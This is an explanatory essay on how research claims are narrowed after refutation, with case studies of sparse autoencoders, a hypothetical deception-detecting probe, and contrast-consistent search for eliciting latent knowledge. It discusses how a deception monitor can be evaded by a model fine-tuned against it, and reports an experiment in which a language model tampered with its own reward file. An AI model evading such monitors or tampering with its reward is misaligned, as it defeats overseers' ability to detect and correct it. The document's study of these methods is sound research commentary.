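# Narrowing the claim after an alignment method is refuted

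## How a research claim is stated, refuted and narrowed

Claim narrowing occurs when someone shows that a published method does not do what people thought it did, and the research group behind it or its supporters then restate what the original result showed in terms consistent with the new evidence. The broad claim is the stronger reading of the result, which the evidence refutes, and the narrow claim is the weaker reading that survives. Usually the narrow claim is that the work was a proof of concept, a baseline or a first step. Sometimes that description is accurate and was in the original paper, but sometimes it appears only after the method has failed.

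Claims are narrowed after refutation in all empirical research. In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, this poses an extra risk because a company may rely on a published method as a safeguard. Learning later that the paper made only the narrow claim does not help anyone who relied on the broad one.

Alignment researchers mostly work on language models, which are large neural networks trained on text. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed across inputs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, while processing a particular input. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on far less data, which changes its weights and therefore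 its behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders are a recent example of a claim being narrowed. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as another, often longer, list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers hoped that each position in the list would stand for a single concept, and often it seemed to. Anthropic found a position for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. Two large evaluations then compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a classifier on the autoencoder's output with one on the raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The autoencoder version did no better, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that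 four simpler techniques detected them better. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat the autoencoder at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, announced that it would give the method lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept both sets of results. They explain that a reconstruction of the activations holds less information than the activations themselves, so a classifier built on it starts at a disadvantage. But they point out that in all the failed tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. They argue that autoencoders are instead good for finding concepts that nobody has named yet, such as the features of a headline that predict clicks. The same five people had published a method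 for doing that earlier in 2025, so they had a stake in the narrow claim.

Nobody in this exchange disputes the measurements. Any disagreement is about what the method is for, which is only one of the things that can change when a claim is narrowed.

### The parts of a claim

A claim about a method has at least five parts. The effect is what the method does. The size is how large and reliable the effect is. The setting is the range of models, data and tasks in which the effect appears. The fourth part is the opponent or difficulty that the method withstands. When the opponent is a person, security researchers describe this part in a threat model, which states the attacker's knowledge, abilities and resources. The fifth part is the purpose, the job someone might use the method for.

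Lantern is a hypothetical probe that reads a chatbot's activations and raises an alarm when the chatbot is deceiving its user. For each part of the claim about Lantern, the table gives a broad version, a finding that would refute it, and a narrow version that could then replace it.

| Part | Broad claim | Defeating evidence | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lantern detects deception | It misses lies that nobody told the chatbot to tell | Lantern detects lying on instruction |
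| Size | It catches 95% of deceptive conversations and flags 1% of honest ones | A larger test gives 70% and 10% | It does clearly better than chance |
| Setting | Any chatbot, any topic | Accuracy falls to chance in long conversations | One chatbot, short factual questions |
| Opponent | A chatbot fine-tuned to slip past monitors | A day of fine-tuning hides the signal | A chatbot that nobody has trained against Lantern |
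| Purpose | It replaces human reviewers | Most of its alarms are false | It picks which conversations reviewers read first |

Each row can change while the other four stay the same. Lantern might concede everything about long conversations and still claim that the probe catches 95% of lies in short factual questions, including lies by a chatbot trained to evade it. A one-line summary such as "Lantern detects deception" states only the effect, and readers will probably fill in the rest generously. The effect can also narrow without any change in wording, because "deception" can mean lying on instruction in the methods section and lying in general everywhere else.

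Size and purpose are harder to separate than the table suggests. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is deceptive and that Lantern monitors 100,000 of them. At the broad claim's rates, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations and also flags 999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. That makes it useless for cutting off users automatically but very good for a team of reviewers, who can read about 1,100 conversations instead of 100,000. At the rates from the larger test, Lantern catches 70 deceptive conversations and flags 9,990 honest ones. Reviewers who read all 10,060 would find seven times as many deceptive conversations as in a random sample of the same size. That is clearly better than chance, but many teams would not have time to read that many, so Lantern could work and still be no use to them.

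A research team can change its purpose without commenting on its past results. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to working directly on problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations. Both shifts are decisions about what to do next, and would count as claim narrowing only if the teams also revised their account of what their earlier papers had shown.

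### Existence proof, proof of concept, baseline, full solution

An existence proof is a single instance offered to show that something is possible, and one genuine instance is enough. To refute it, a critic has to show that the instance is not genuine, for example by finding a bug in the code or test answers that had leaked into the training data. Failures elsewhere do not refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the logical reason, which is that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because not seeing a unicorn here leaves open that there is one somewhere else. By contrast, a single black swan refutes the universal statement "all swans are white", which no number of white swans can establish.

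The safety claim "No attacker with this budget can remove the safeguard" is universal, so one successful attack refutes it. If researchers then claim only that "the safeguard held in at least one setting", they are making an existence claim, which no number of successful attacks in other settings can refute. They have replaced a claim that a critic could refute by experiment with one that is close to irrefutable.

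An existence proof doesn't show how often an effect occurs, how large it is, or whether it occurs where it is needed. The so-called Mozart effect is an example from psychology. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that college students did better on spatial reasoning after listening to ten minutes of a Mozart sonata, by the equivalent of 8 or 9 IQ points. By 1999 psychologists had published twenty comparisons of Mozart with silence, covering 714 people, and the average gain was about 1.4 points. Rauscher answered that failures to reproduce the effect did not disprove it, any more than some people's failure to get bread to rise disproves the existence of yeast, and that the effect had only ever concerned one kind of spatial task.

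The yeast argument is logically sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or in what settings it occurs. Policy depends on both, and Georgia's governor, Zell Miller, had by then proposed sending every newborn home from hospital with a classical music CD, although the original subjects were not infants. Rauscher and Hinton (2006) attribute much of the controversy to the misconception that Mozart raises general intelligence. A critical account in *Trends in Psychology* argues that Rauscher and her colleague Shaw fed the frenzy by also claiming that the sonata could reverse the effects of senile dementia and epileptic seizures.

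Safety researchers also offer existence proofs of bad behaviour. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Anthropic published in June 2024, trained a language model on a curriculum of increasingly objectionable tasks. In very rare cases, the model then edited the file that computed its own reward. It never did so without the curriculum. The experiment therefore shows that a model can tamper with its reward, but gives little guidance on how likely this is after ordinary training. A reader who thinks the set-up artificial can accept the result and still not worry much.

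A proof of concept shows that an approach works at all in one chosen setting. Unlike an existence proof, which concerns only an outcome, it also suggests that the approach deserves more work. It requires a working run in a described setting and some reason to think that the approach produced the success. A critic can refute it by repeating the experiment in the same setting and getting nothing, or by showing that a control does as well. For example, if a probe pointed in a random direction caught as many lies as Lantern, Lantern would not be a proof of concept. Failures in similar settings don't refute the demonstration, but they weaken the case for more work, and after enough of them the proof of concept is no longer a reason to continue.

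A baseline is a simple method offered as the standard that better methods should beat. Its supporters have to show that it is easy to run, that they have tuned it competently, and that its score is known on tasks people care about. It is undermined by the discovery that it was badly tuned, so that beating it meant little, or that something simpler already does better. Losing to a newer method does not refute it, because a baseline is meant to be beaten. Ordinary classifiers on raw activations, for example, beat the autoencoders at detecting known concepts, so nobody could plausibly fall back on calling autoencoders a baseline for that task. Calling a method a baseline also implies that the next step is to build something better and report the comparison.

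Researchers who claim a full solution are claiming that their method removes the problem wherever it arises. Finite testing can't fully establish this. The best available support is an argument that covers every case, or a long record of capable people trying and failing to break the method. One real counterexample refutes the claim. If the claim were true, further work on the problem would be largely unnecessary. Few researchers would explicitly claim a full solution, but readers can still come away believing there is one if the title names the whole problem and the limitations appear late in the paper.

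In logic, one counterexample refutes a general claim, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper himself allowed that a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because the observation may be biased or the measurement wrong. Philosophers call a related difficulty the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that no experiment tests a theory by itself, only the theory together with assumptions about instruments, procedure and much else. In machine learning, those assumptions include that the critic ran the code properly and chose sensible training settings. Authors who reply "you trained it wrongly" may be right, but they are then defending the broad claim rather than narrowing it. Someone can check their reply by training the model their way.

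### Motte-and-bailey

The best-known name for a dishonest retreat in an argument, "motte and bailey", comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's attack on postmodernist philosophy, *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In a medieval castle, the bailey is the pleasant land where people want to live, protected only by a ditch. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The inhabitants withdraw to the tower when attackers press hard and return to the land when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the position that its proponents want but can barely defend, and the motte is a dull position that they do not much want but can defend.

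Shackel's simplest example is what he calls a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous sentence in which a trivial truth makes an exciting falsehood seem credible. "Reality is socially constructed" sounds like the claim that people make the facts. When challenged, the speaker says it means that people make their beliefs about the facts, which no one had denied. Shackel's longer example is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is already power and also defined "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. He replaces "truth" with this definition throughout Foucault's text and is left with what he considers mundane remarks about institutions. Replacing "deception" with "lying on instruction" in Lantern's summary would similarly show how much of its interest remains.

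In 2014, as the term was spreading, Shackel corrected two common readings of it. He argued that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of propositions, not a fallacy, which is a bad argument. It also doesn't have to involve equivocation, meaning a shift in the sense of a word, since people can simply assert the bold propositions on some occasions and the modest ones on others. However, *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) still presents equivocation as the usual mechanism on Shackel's account. Shackel concluded from his two corrections that if one person advances the bold claim and another defends the modest one, neither has committed a fallacy. But people who declare their adherence to the doctrine are still open to criticism, because some of them advance the bold claim while others make it harder to attack by defending the modest one. How far this applies to a research method is debatable.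 A method's users have not signed up to a doctrine, and it seems hard to hold careful researchers responsible for every enthusiast who cites their paper.

The popular version of the motte and bailey is Scott Alexander's. *Motte And Bailey* (2014), a blog post from August, quotes at length an earlier essay in which he used the term. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014), from November, describes it as a sequence. Someone makes a bold, controversial statement. When challenged, they retreat to an obvious one and insist they meant that all along, so the challenger looks foolish. Once the argument is over, they return to the bold statement. One of his examples is the seller of a quack remedy who promises to cure cancer, tells sceptics that even a placebo gives patients hope, and then goes back to promising less knowledgeable patients a cure.

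Alexander also describes the reverse of the motte-and-bailey, the weak man, which means attacking a view through its least defensible real supporter. People who know both terms can get stuck, with one side complaining of a weak man and the other of a motte-and-bailey. This is close to what happens when a critic refutes a method as the press release described it and the researchers answer with the limitations section. Alexander's remedy is to drop the disputed label and name the proposition under debate, which makes a change of subject easy to spot. He adds that if it is at all difficult to tell who is doing what, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. That seems right for his examples, arguments about feminism or religion, but research papers at least leave a dated text in which readers can check what was originally claimed.

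Shackel wrote that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. That may be true of philosophical doctrines whose whole appeal lies in the bailey, the broad claim that is hard to defend. But the motte of a research result, its narrower and more defensible claim, can be useful on its own. If Lantern does detect lying on instruction, that is a modest and useful fact, even if broader claims were made for it at conferences.

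### Correction and ad hoc rescue

Retreating from a refuted claim is normal in science, and Karl Popper's work is the usual starting point for telling acceptable retreats from unacceptable ones. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) held that a good theory forbids things, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. Some testable theories fail their tests, but their admirers still defend them, either by adding an assumption made up for the purpose, known as an ad hoc assumption, or by reinterpreting the theory so that the failure no longer counts. Popper thought a theory could always be rescued this way, but that the rescue lowers or destroys its scientific standing. He called such a rescue a conventionalist stratagem.

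Popper did not object to every hypothesis added to save a theory. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated its position. Neptune was discovered in 1846. Popper considered the extra hypothesis legitimate because it generated a new prediction that could have failed. His contrasting case was Marxism. Contrary to Marxist predictions, capitalism had not destroyed itself, and the first communist revolutions had come in relatively undeveloped economies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his complaint, Marxists blamed counter-revolutionaries without specifying which of their actions had mattered or what anyone should now expect to see.

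These moves differ mostly in what happens to the broad claim. If Lantern misses a batch of lies in long conversations, its developers could reply that those were not really deception, without offering an independent way to tell what is. This is an ad hoc rescue, because it keeps the broad claim and lets nothing count against it. They could propose that the signal moves to a later layer of the network in long conversations and predict that a probe there will find it, which is the Neptune move. They could write that Lantern does not work on long conversations and stop saying that it does, which is ordinary correction. Or they could tell the critic that Lantern was only ever about short factual questions, then describe it as a deception detector in a funding application six months later. Only this last sequence is a motte-and-bailey, and when the developers answer their critic, it may look exactly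 like ordinary correction.

By Popper's measure, even an honest correction is a loss, because the narrow claim rules out less than the broad one did. The narrow claim is still respectable because it rules something out. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a claim. A prior caveat, meaning a statement of the narrow claim published before the refuting evidence appeared, partly meets this standard, because it at least shows that the researchers did not invent the limit to escape the result. It is one of several signs that distinguish clarification from retreat.

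The autoencoder restatement does fairly well by these standards. Peng and colleagues concede the failed tasks openly, and their narrow claim can be tested, since someone could show that a simpler method produces better lists of unknown concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites the work under what appears to be its earlier title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The version in the proceedings of a 2026 machine-learning conference drops the second half of that title, and its introduction includes a paragraph about increasingly positive results on known concepts too. That paragraph cites new experiments in support of the wider claim, which makes it an ordinary scientific argument that may turn out to be wrong, though a suspicious reader might see it as a return to the bailey.

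## Contrast-consistent search and the reply that it never claimed to solve ELK

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a real probe designed for some of the same purposes as the hypothetical Lantern. Collin Burns and three colleagues published it in December 2022 as a way to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, without using labels for which statements are true. Many alignment researchers took it as progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), one of their field's best-known open problems. A year later, a team at Google and Google DeepMind showed that the method often finds something other than knowledge. Burns had written long before then that the paper did not show several things readers were taking from it, so his narrow claim came before the refutation. But the refutation also counted against a claim he had not given up.

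### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the ELK problem in a December 2021 report. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A person looking at the screen would think the diamond was still there. The system's network may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it has learned to predict what happens in the vault. The task is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the network's activations, so that its answers match the network's information and not the person's impression.

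Training a reporter is difficult because people can only label situations they understand. One possible reporter gives the network's information about the vault. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the screen would believe. The two agree on every example that people label correctly, so training on those examples can't favor one over the other. They disagree when the thief has swapped the diamond, which is when someone would most want to know.

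Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that works in the worst case, however the network stores its knowledge, so one conceivable network that defeats a method counts as a refutation. In the average case, a method only has to work on the networks that ordinary training tends to produce. These may represent truth in a conveniently simple way, but only experiments can show whether they do. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes ELK in its related-work section as a worst-case theoretical problem, and its own problem as an empirical one on which researchers can make progress with current models.

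### How CCS works

CCS is based on the idea that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. If the probability that cats are mammals is 0.9, the probability that they are not should be 0.1. A probe that satisfies this rule might identify true statements without anyone labeling them.

Burns and colleagues take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts are called a contrast pair, written x⁺ and x⁻. One of them is correct, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records its activations for each.

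The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe could just detect that. So Burns and colleagues normalize the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If an activation averages 5 across the "Yes" texts and 1 across the "No" texts, it averages 0 in both groups afterwards.

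The probe is a weighted sum of these normalised activations, squashed into a number between 0 and 1. That number, p, is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to one. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would avoid this penalty, so the second term adds another unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0 + 0.01 for a probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1, 0 + 0.25 for one that gives both 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 for one that gives both 0.9.

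To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a result above 0.5 means "Yes". But the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, because a probe that gives every true text 0.1 and every false one 0.9 has the same loss as one that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which uses a little labelled information and means that no probe can score below 50%. An appendix describes a way to choose between the readings without labels, at least in principle.

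"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples. It tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and commonsense questions. The averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and zero-shot prompting 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance the model's two possible answers. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe. CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 12.7 points on T5 but trailed it by 2.2 on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be a little under 2 points.

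The main aim, though, was a probe that still works when a model's output is false, so Burns and colleagues placed a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. On one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They call this an initial proof of concept, which seems about right, though the evidence is thin. Most of the models were not misled by the wrong answers. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had much the same effect as wrong ones, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because it led the model to copy mistakes. CCS accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when the probe read activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that produces its output.

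### The paper and the companion post

The paper's title sounds like an answer to ELK, with "discovering" in place of "eliciting". Its abstract is more cautious and describes the results as an initial step towards discovering what models know, as distinct from what they say. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues suggest that an external source of truth may not be necessary, because it may be possible to find a model's own representation of truth. The results section includes the headings "CCS finds a task-agnostic representation of truth" and "Truth is a salient feature". The text under the first heading says only that models may have such a representation and that CCS may approximately find it, so someone who skims the headings gets a broader claim than someone who reads every sentence.

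About a week after the paper appeared, Burns published a blog post for alignment researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022). In it, he lists six things he does not think the paper shows. The paper's main text covers only some of them.

| What Burns says the paper does not show | What the main text has on it |
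|---|---|
| Future models will represent truth simply, even when humans don't know the answer | A warning that CCS depends on such a direction and that it is unclear when one exists |
| Existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense | Quotation marks around "beliefs" |
| A probe can separate what a model believes from what a human would say | Nothing |
| CCS can recover superhuman knowledge | Nothing, although this is much of the motivation |
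| CCS can catch a model that is actively deceiving people | A plain statement that they did not test this |
| CCS is ready for real applications | A list of improvements still to make, including to its reliability |

The paper's tone can differ from the post's even where both include the same caveat. In the limitations section, Burns and colleagues concede that nobody tested CCS on active lying. But a few paragraphs earlier, they imagine AI players of Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying, and suggest that techniques like CCS may still be able to detect the players' lies. In the post, Burns uses Diplomacy as an example of something the paper does not show.

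The most serious omission is the difference between what a model believes and what a human would say, because that is the central difficulty of ELK. In the post, Burns guesses that current models may represent roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. If he is right, CCS could have recovered at most human opinion from these six models, and "latent knowledge" is a generous name for that. He also says outright that the paper does not deal with this problem. Someone who read only the paper could not have known that its lead author thought so.

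The post is consistent with the paper on ELK. Burns calls his problem similar to ELK, but says he is happy to take an empirical perspective that does not assume the worst case. He also assumes that the model isn't actively trying to hide its representations. He describes CCS as a surprisingly good prototype, but definitely not the final method. CCS still occasionally performed at chance, and it seemed less consistent on models that generate text one word at a time, as most chatbots do.

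Burns's post claims less than the paper about what the experiments showed, but it is much more ambitious about where they might lead. Burns thought a refined version of CCS could become a key component of an alignment scheme. He supposed that a future model would represent only a few truth-like features, such as what is actually true, what a human would say, and perhaps what a misaligned AI would say. Running CCS repeatedly could list them all, and further tests could then identify the model's own view. For example, on a question that no human can answer, the human-opinion feature should be near 50/50 while the model's own feature is confident. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits of information would still be missing at that stage, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

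### A probe that detects "banana"

Some of the evidence against CCS was in the original paper. Burns and colleagues had also tried two simpler methods that use contrast pairs but ignore the rule about negation. One, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It scored 69.2% and the other method scored 69.8%, against 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is easy to find inside a model. In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued from the same numbers that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy and that the CCS loss may not matter much, since the simpler methods were 97 to 98% as accurate without the negation rule.

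Other critics questioned what CCS was finding. In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, so there was no single truth direction for CCS to find. Later that year, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS sometimes learns features with no correlation to truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

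Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss does not determine how a probe sorts questions. Their first theorem is that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in some arbitrary way without changing its loss.

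In their most memorable example, the researcher writes each film review twice, once labelled positive (x⁺) and once labelled negative (x⁻), then adds "Banana" to both copies for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both copies for the rest. A probe could then give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 whenever the word is "Banana", and the reverse whenever it is "Shed".

| Review | Added word | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
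|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Unfavourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Favourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |
| Unfavourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

For a "Banana" review, the two terms of the loss are [1 − (1 − 0)]² and min(1, 0)², and both are zero. For a "Shed" review, they are [0 − (1 − 1)]² and min(0, 1)², which are also zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss because its probabilities add up to one and it is completely confident. But it calls every "Banana" review positive, whatever the reviewer thought of the film, and it is right half the time.

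This zero-loss probe has to combine the added word with the label, so it is not quite a plain banana detector, a point that confused at least one careful reader when the results came out. A plain detector would give both texts in a pair the same probability, for a loss of 2 on every "Banana" review and 1 on every "Shed" review. One author replied that language models do seem to represent such combinations along directions of their own. The normalisation step removes the label by itself, but not its combination with something else. It isn't clear that a stricter normalisation would help, because a probe for the review's real sentiment also has to combine that sentiment with the label, and removing all such combinations would remove what CCS is meant to find.

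The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a weighted sum of activations can express them. Burns and colleagues had claimed only that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in this way. That claim is about real models, not every conceivable probe, so the experiments refute it, but the proof that a banana probe could exist does not.

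### What CCS found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues ran the banana test on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, training each type of probe from 50 random starting points. With ordinary prompts, the methods classified the reviews well, much as Burns and colleagues had reported. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, mostly sorted the reviews by banana and shed instead. The results for CCS varied with the starting point, and from many of them it sorted the reviews perfectly by banana and shed.

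Real datasets do not have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the next experiment was more natural. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose opinions everyone copies, and each review came with her opinion of it, positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a model further trained to follow instructions, the result was this clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In a subtler version, Alice classified texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes reproduced her mistake on new texts about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, so CCS, which was designed around the logic of truth, did worse here than methods that ignore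 it.

Another experiment, with no added distraction, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt said to interpret the question literally. If they were detecting what the model knows, that instruction should make little difference. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

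These results are not conclusive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the Alice experiment may not represent her opinion and could instead detect whether the two appearances of "positive" or "negative" in the text match. They also tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs associated with particular political views, but mostly got inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a 90 to 95% chance of being right, and one gave it 75%. The strongest objection is that they planted most of the distractions themselves. They answer that in real use nobody knows which accidental patterns a dataset contains. For example, the questions might all happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

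When they announced the paper, five of the six authors also polled themselves on whether CCS would be useful. They put the probability that it would not directly help any alignment strategy at over 95%, and at 70% for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. They were disappointed, because they had hoped to use CCS to build a deception detector and had spent a lot of time trying to make it work.

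### Does the narrow claim survive?

The CCS paper said, before anyone had refuted the method, that it did not claim to solve ELK in the worst case, and the companion post repeated this. That makes it a clear prior caveat, but it gets less credit than it might because it doesn't answer the main criticism.

Farquhar and colleagues objected mainly to the reason Burns and colleagues had given for expecting CCS to work, that truth has a structure few other features share, rather than to its falling short of a full solution. Burns repeats this reason in the post to support his hope of listing a small number of truth-like features and choosing between them. Of the five parts of a claim, setting ELK aside narrows the purpose, but the critics had attacked the effect. They also considered the average case separately and concluded that CCS gives no positive evidence there either.

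The claim that survives is close to the first thing Burns said the paper did show, that statements can be classified as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy from a model's activations, without human labels. The critics reproduced this with ordinary prompts. Even this claim needs a qualification, because Burns used the test labels to decide which of the probe's two outputs meant "true". If a probe guessed at random on 400 questions, choosing the better reading would raise its expected score only from 50% to about 52%. A probe that tracks some feature related to the answer could gain more. For example, if it is right 40% of the time, reversing its outputs makes it right 60% of the time.

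The two sides disagree less about current models than the word "refute" suggests. The critics say they have seen no evidence that CCS recovers a model's own knowledge rather than that of a character it is simulating, and Burns had already guessed that current models hold little more than what a human would say. They disagree mainly about how many truth-like features a future model will have. Burns expected a handful. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because a model that predicts internet text has reason to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. One commenter under Burns's post thought the number of directions satisfying the loss could grow exponentially with the size of the activations, but others disputed whether most of these would be real features. Nobody has settled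 the question, and the banana experiment can't, but the Alice experiments are some evidence against Burns's view.

Burns commented on a draft of the critics' paper, but neither he nor his co-authors appear to have published a response. The reply that CCS never claimed to solve ELK therefore has to be pieced together from what they wrote in December 2022. A motte-and-bailey requires someone to return to the bold claim after the criticism ends, and there is no sign here that anyone did.

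### How readers took it

Readers were enthusiastic. One reviewer that month wrote that a solution to ELK would dwarf every other accomplishment in AI safety to date, then introduced the paper as a new approach to ELK. A later reviewer reported that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, called it "Very Dignified Work!" A forum moderator who featured the DeepMind announcement a year later knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction.

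Early on, a commenter who worked on ELK told Burns it was unsurprising that CCS competed with zero-shot prompting, since a model probably has a clear representation of something very close to what it is about to output. On that view, only the margin over prompting is informative, and the margin was small. Burns answered that he had found it surprising to match prompting without labels, but he agreed that the paper gave little evidence about how future models would represent the answers to superhuman questions.

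By January 2024, someone had posted a long review of the episode beneath Burns's post. The reviewer was not a specialist in probing and had spent about eight hours on it, half of them rereading the literature. They praised the post as substantially more nuanced than the paper and thought it accurately listed what the paper does and doesn't show. They found the paper's results somewhat overstated and its presentation somewhat misleading, and they doubted that CCS in its original form is a promising way to elicit knowledge. One complaint was the use of test labels, which the paper mentions in only one sentence while repeatedly calling the method unsupervised. The reviewer still credited Burns with running an experiment that others, including the reviewer, had expected to fail.

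Another commenter put more of the blame on readers, writing that many had dramatically overrated the results because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and why it worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. Someone else replied that this was no worse than for other papers popular in the same community. The first commenter agreed but thought the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer, probably because the ideas in the post were good. A third suggested that it helped that the paper came out when ELK was new and exciting, and that people wanted a neat mathematical account of truth to succeed.

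Burns had written his caveats for the same alignment researchers who got carried away, so the caveats' absence from the paper can't be the whole explanation. The caveats appeared a week after the paper, in a separate document, alongside an optimistic plan for aligning superhuman models. Burns and colleagues could have said in one sentence of the limitations section that they had not tried to distinguish a model's beliefs from human opinion, though it is harder to say whether readers would have taken any notice.

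### Later work on unsupervised elicitation

Contrast pairs have held up better than the CCS loss. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Because these errors are known, researchers can use the models for something close to the test of lying that Burns wanted but didn't have. Probes on the middle layers usually reported the correct answer even when the model's output was false. The best probe was an ordinary classifier trained on labeled contrast pairs. This supports Emmons's view that CCS's performance came mainly from its contrast pairs, though the classifier needs the supervision that CCS was meant to avoid.

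Others have tried to repair the method. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) removes the terms of the CCS loss one at a time and finds that one is necessary, but not for the reason that originally motivated it. The paper proposes defining consistency in relative terms, which makes the whole objective linear. Researchers can then find the candidate directions by solving an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation, instead of training a probe from a random starting point as CCS does. That should help with the erratic results Farquhar and colleagues saw across starting points, but it doesn't by itself show that the directions are the model's knowledge.

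Internal coherence maximization, published in June 2025, uses no probe. It searches for a set of labels that a language model can predict well from one another and that do not contradict each other, then fine-tunes the model on them. This is a much richer test of consistency than a single rule about negation. Its developers found that it still depends on the concept already being prominent in the model. For example, it could not learn an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. For ELK, the old worry remains that the most prominent coherent set of answers may be the one a human would give.

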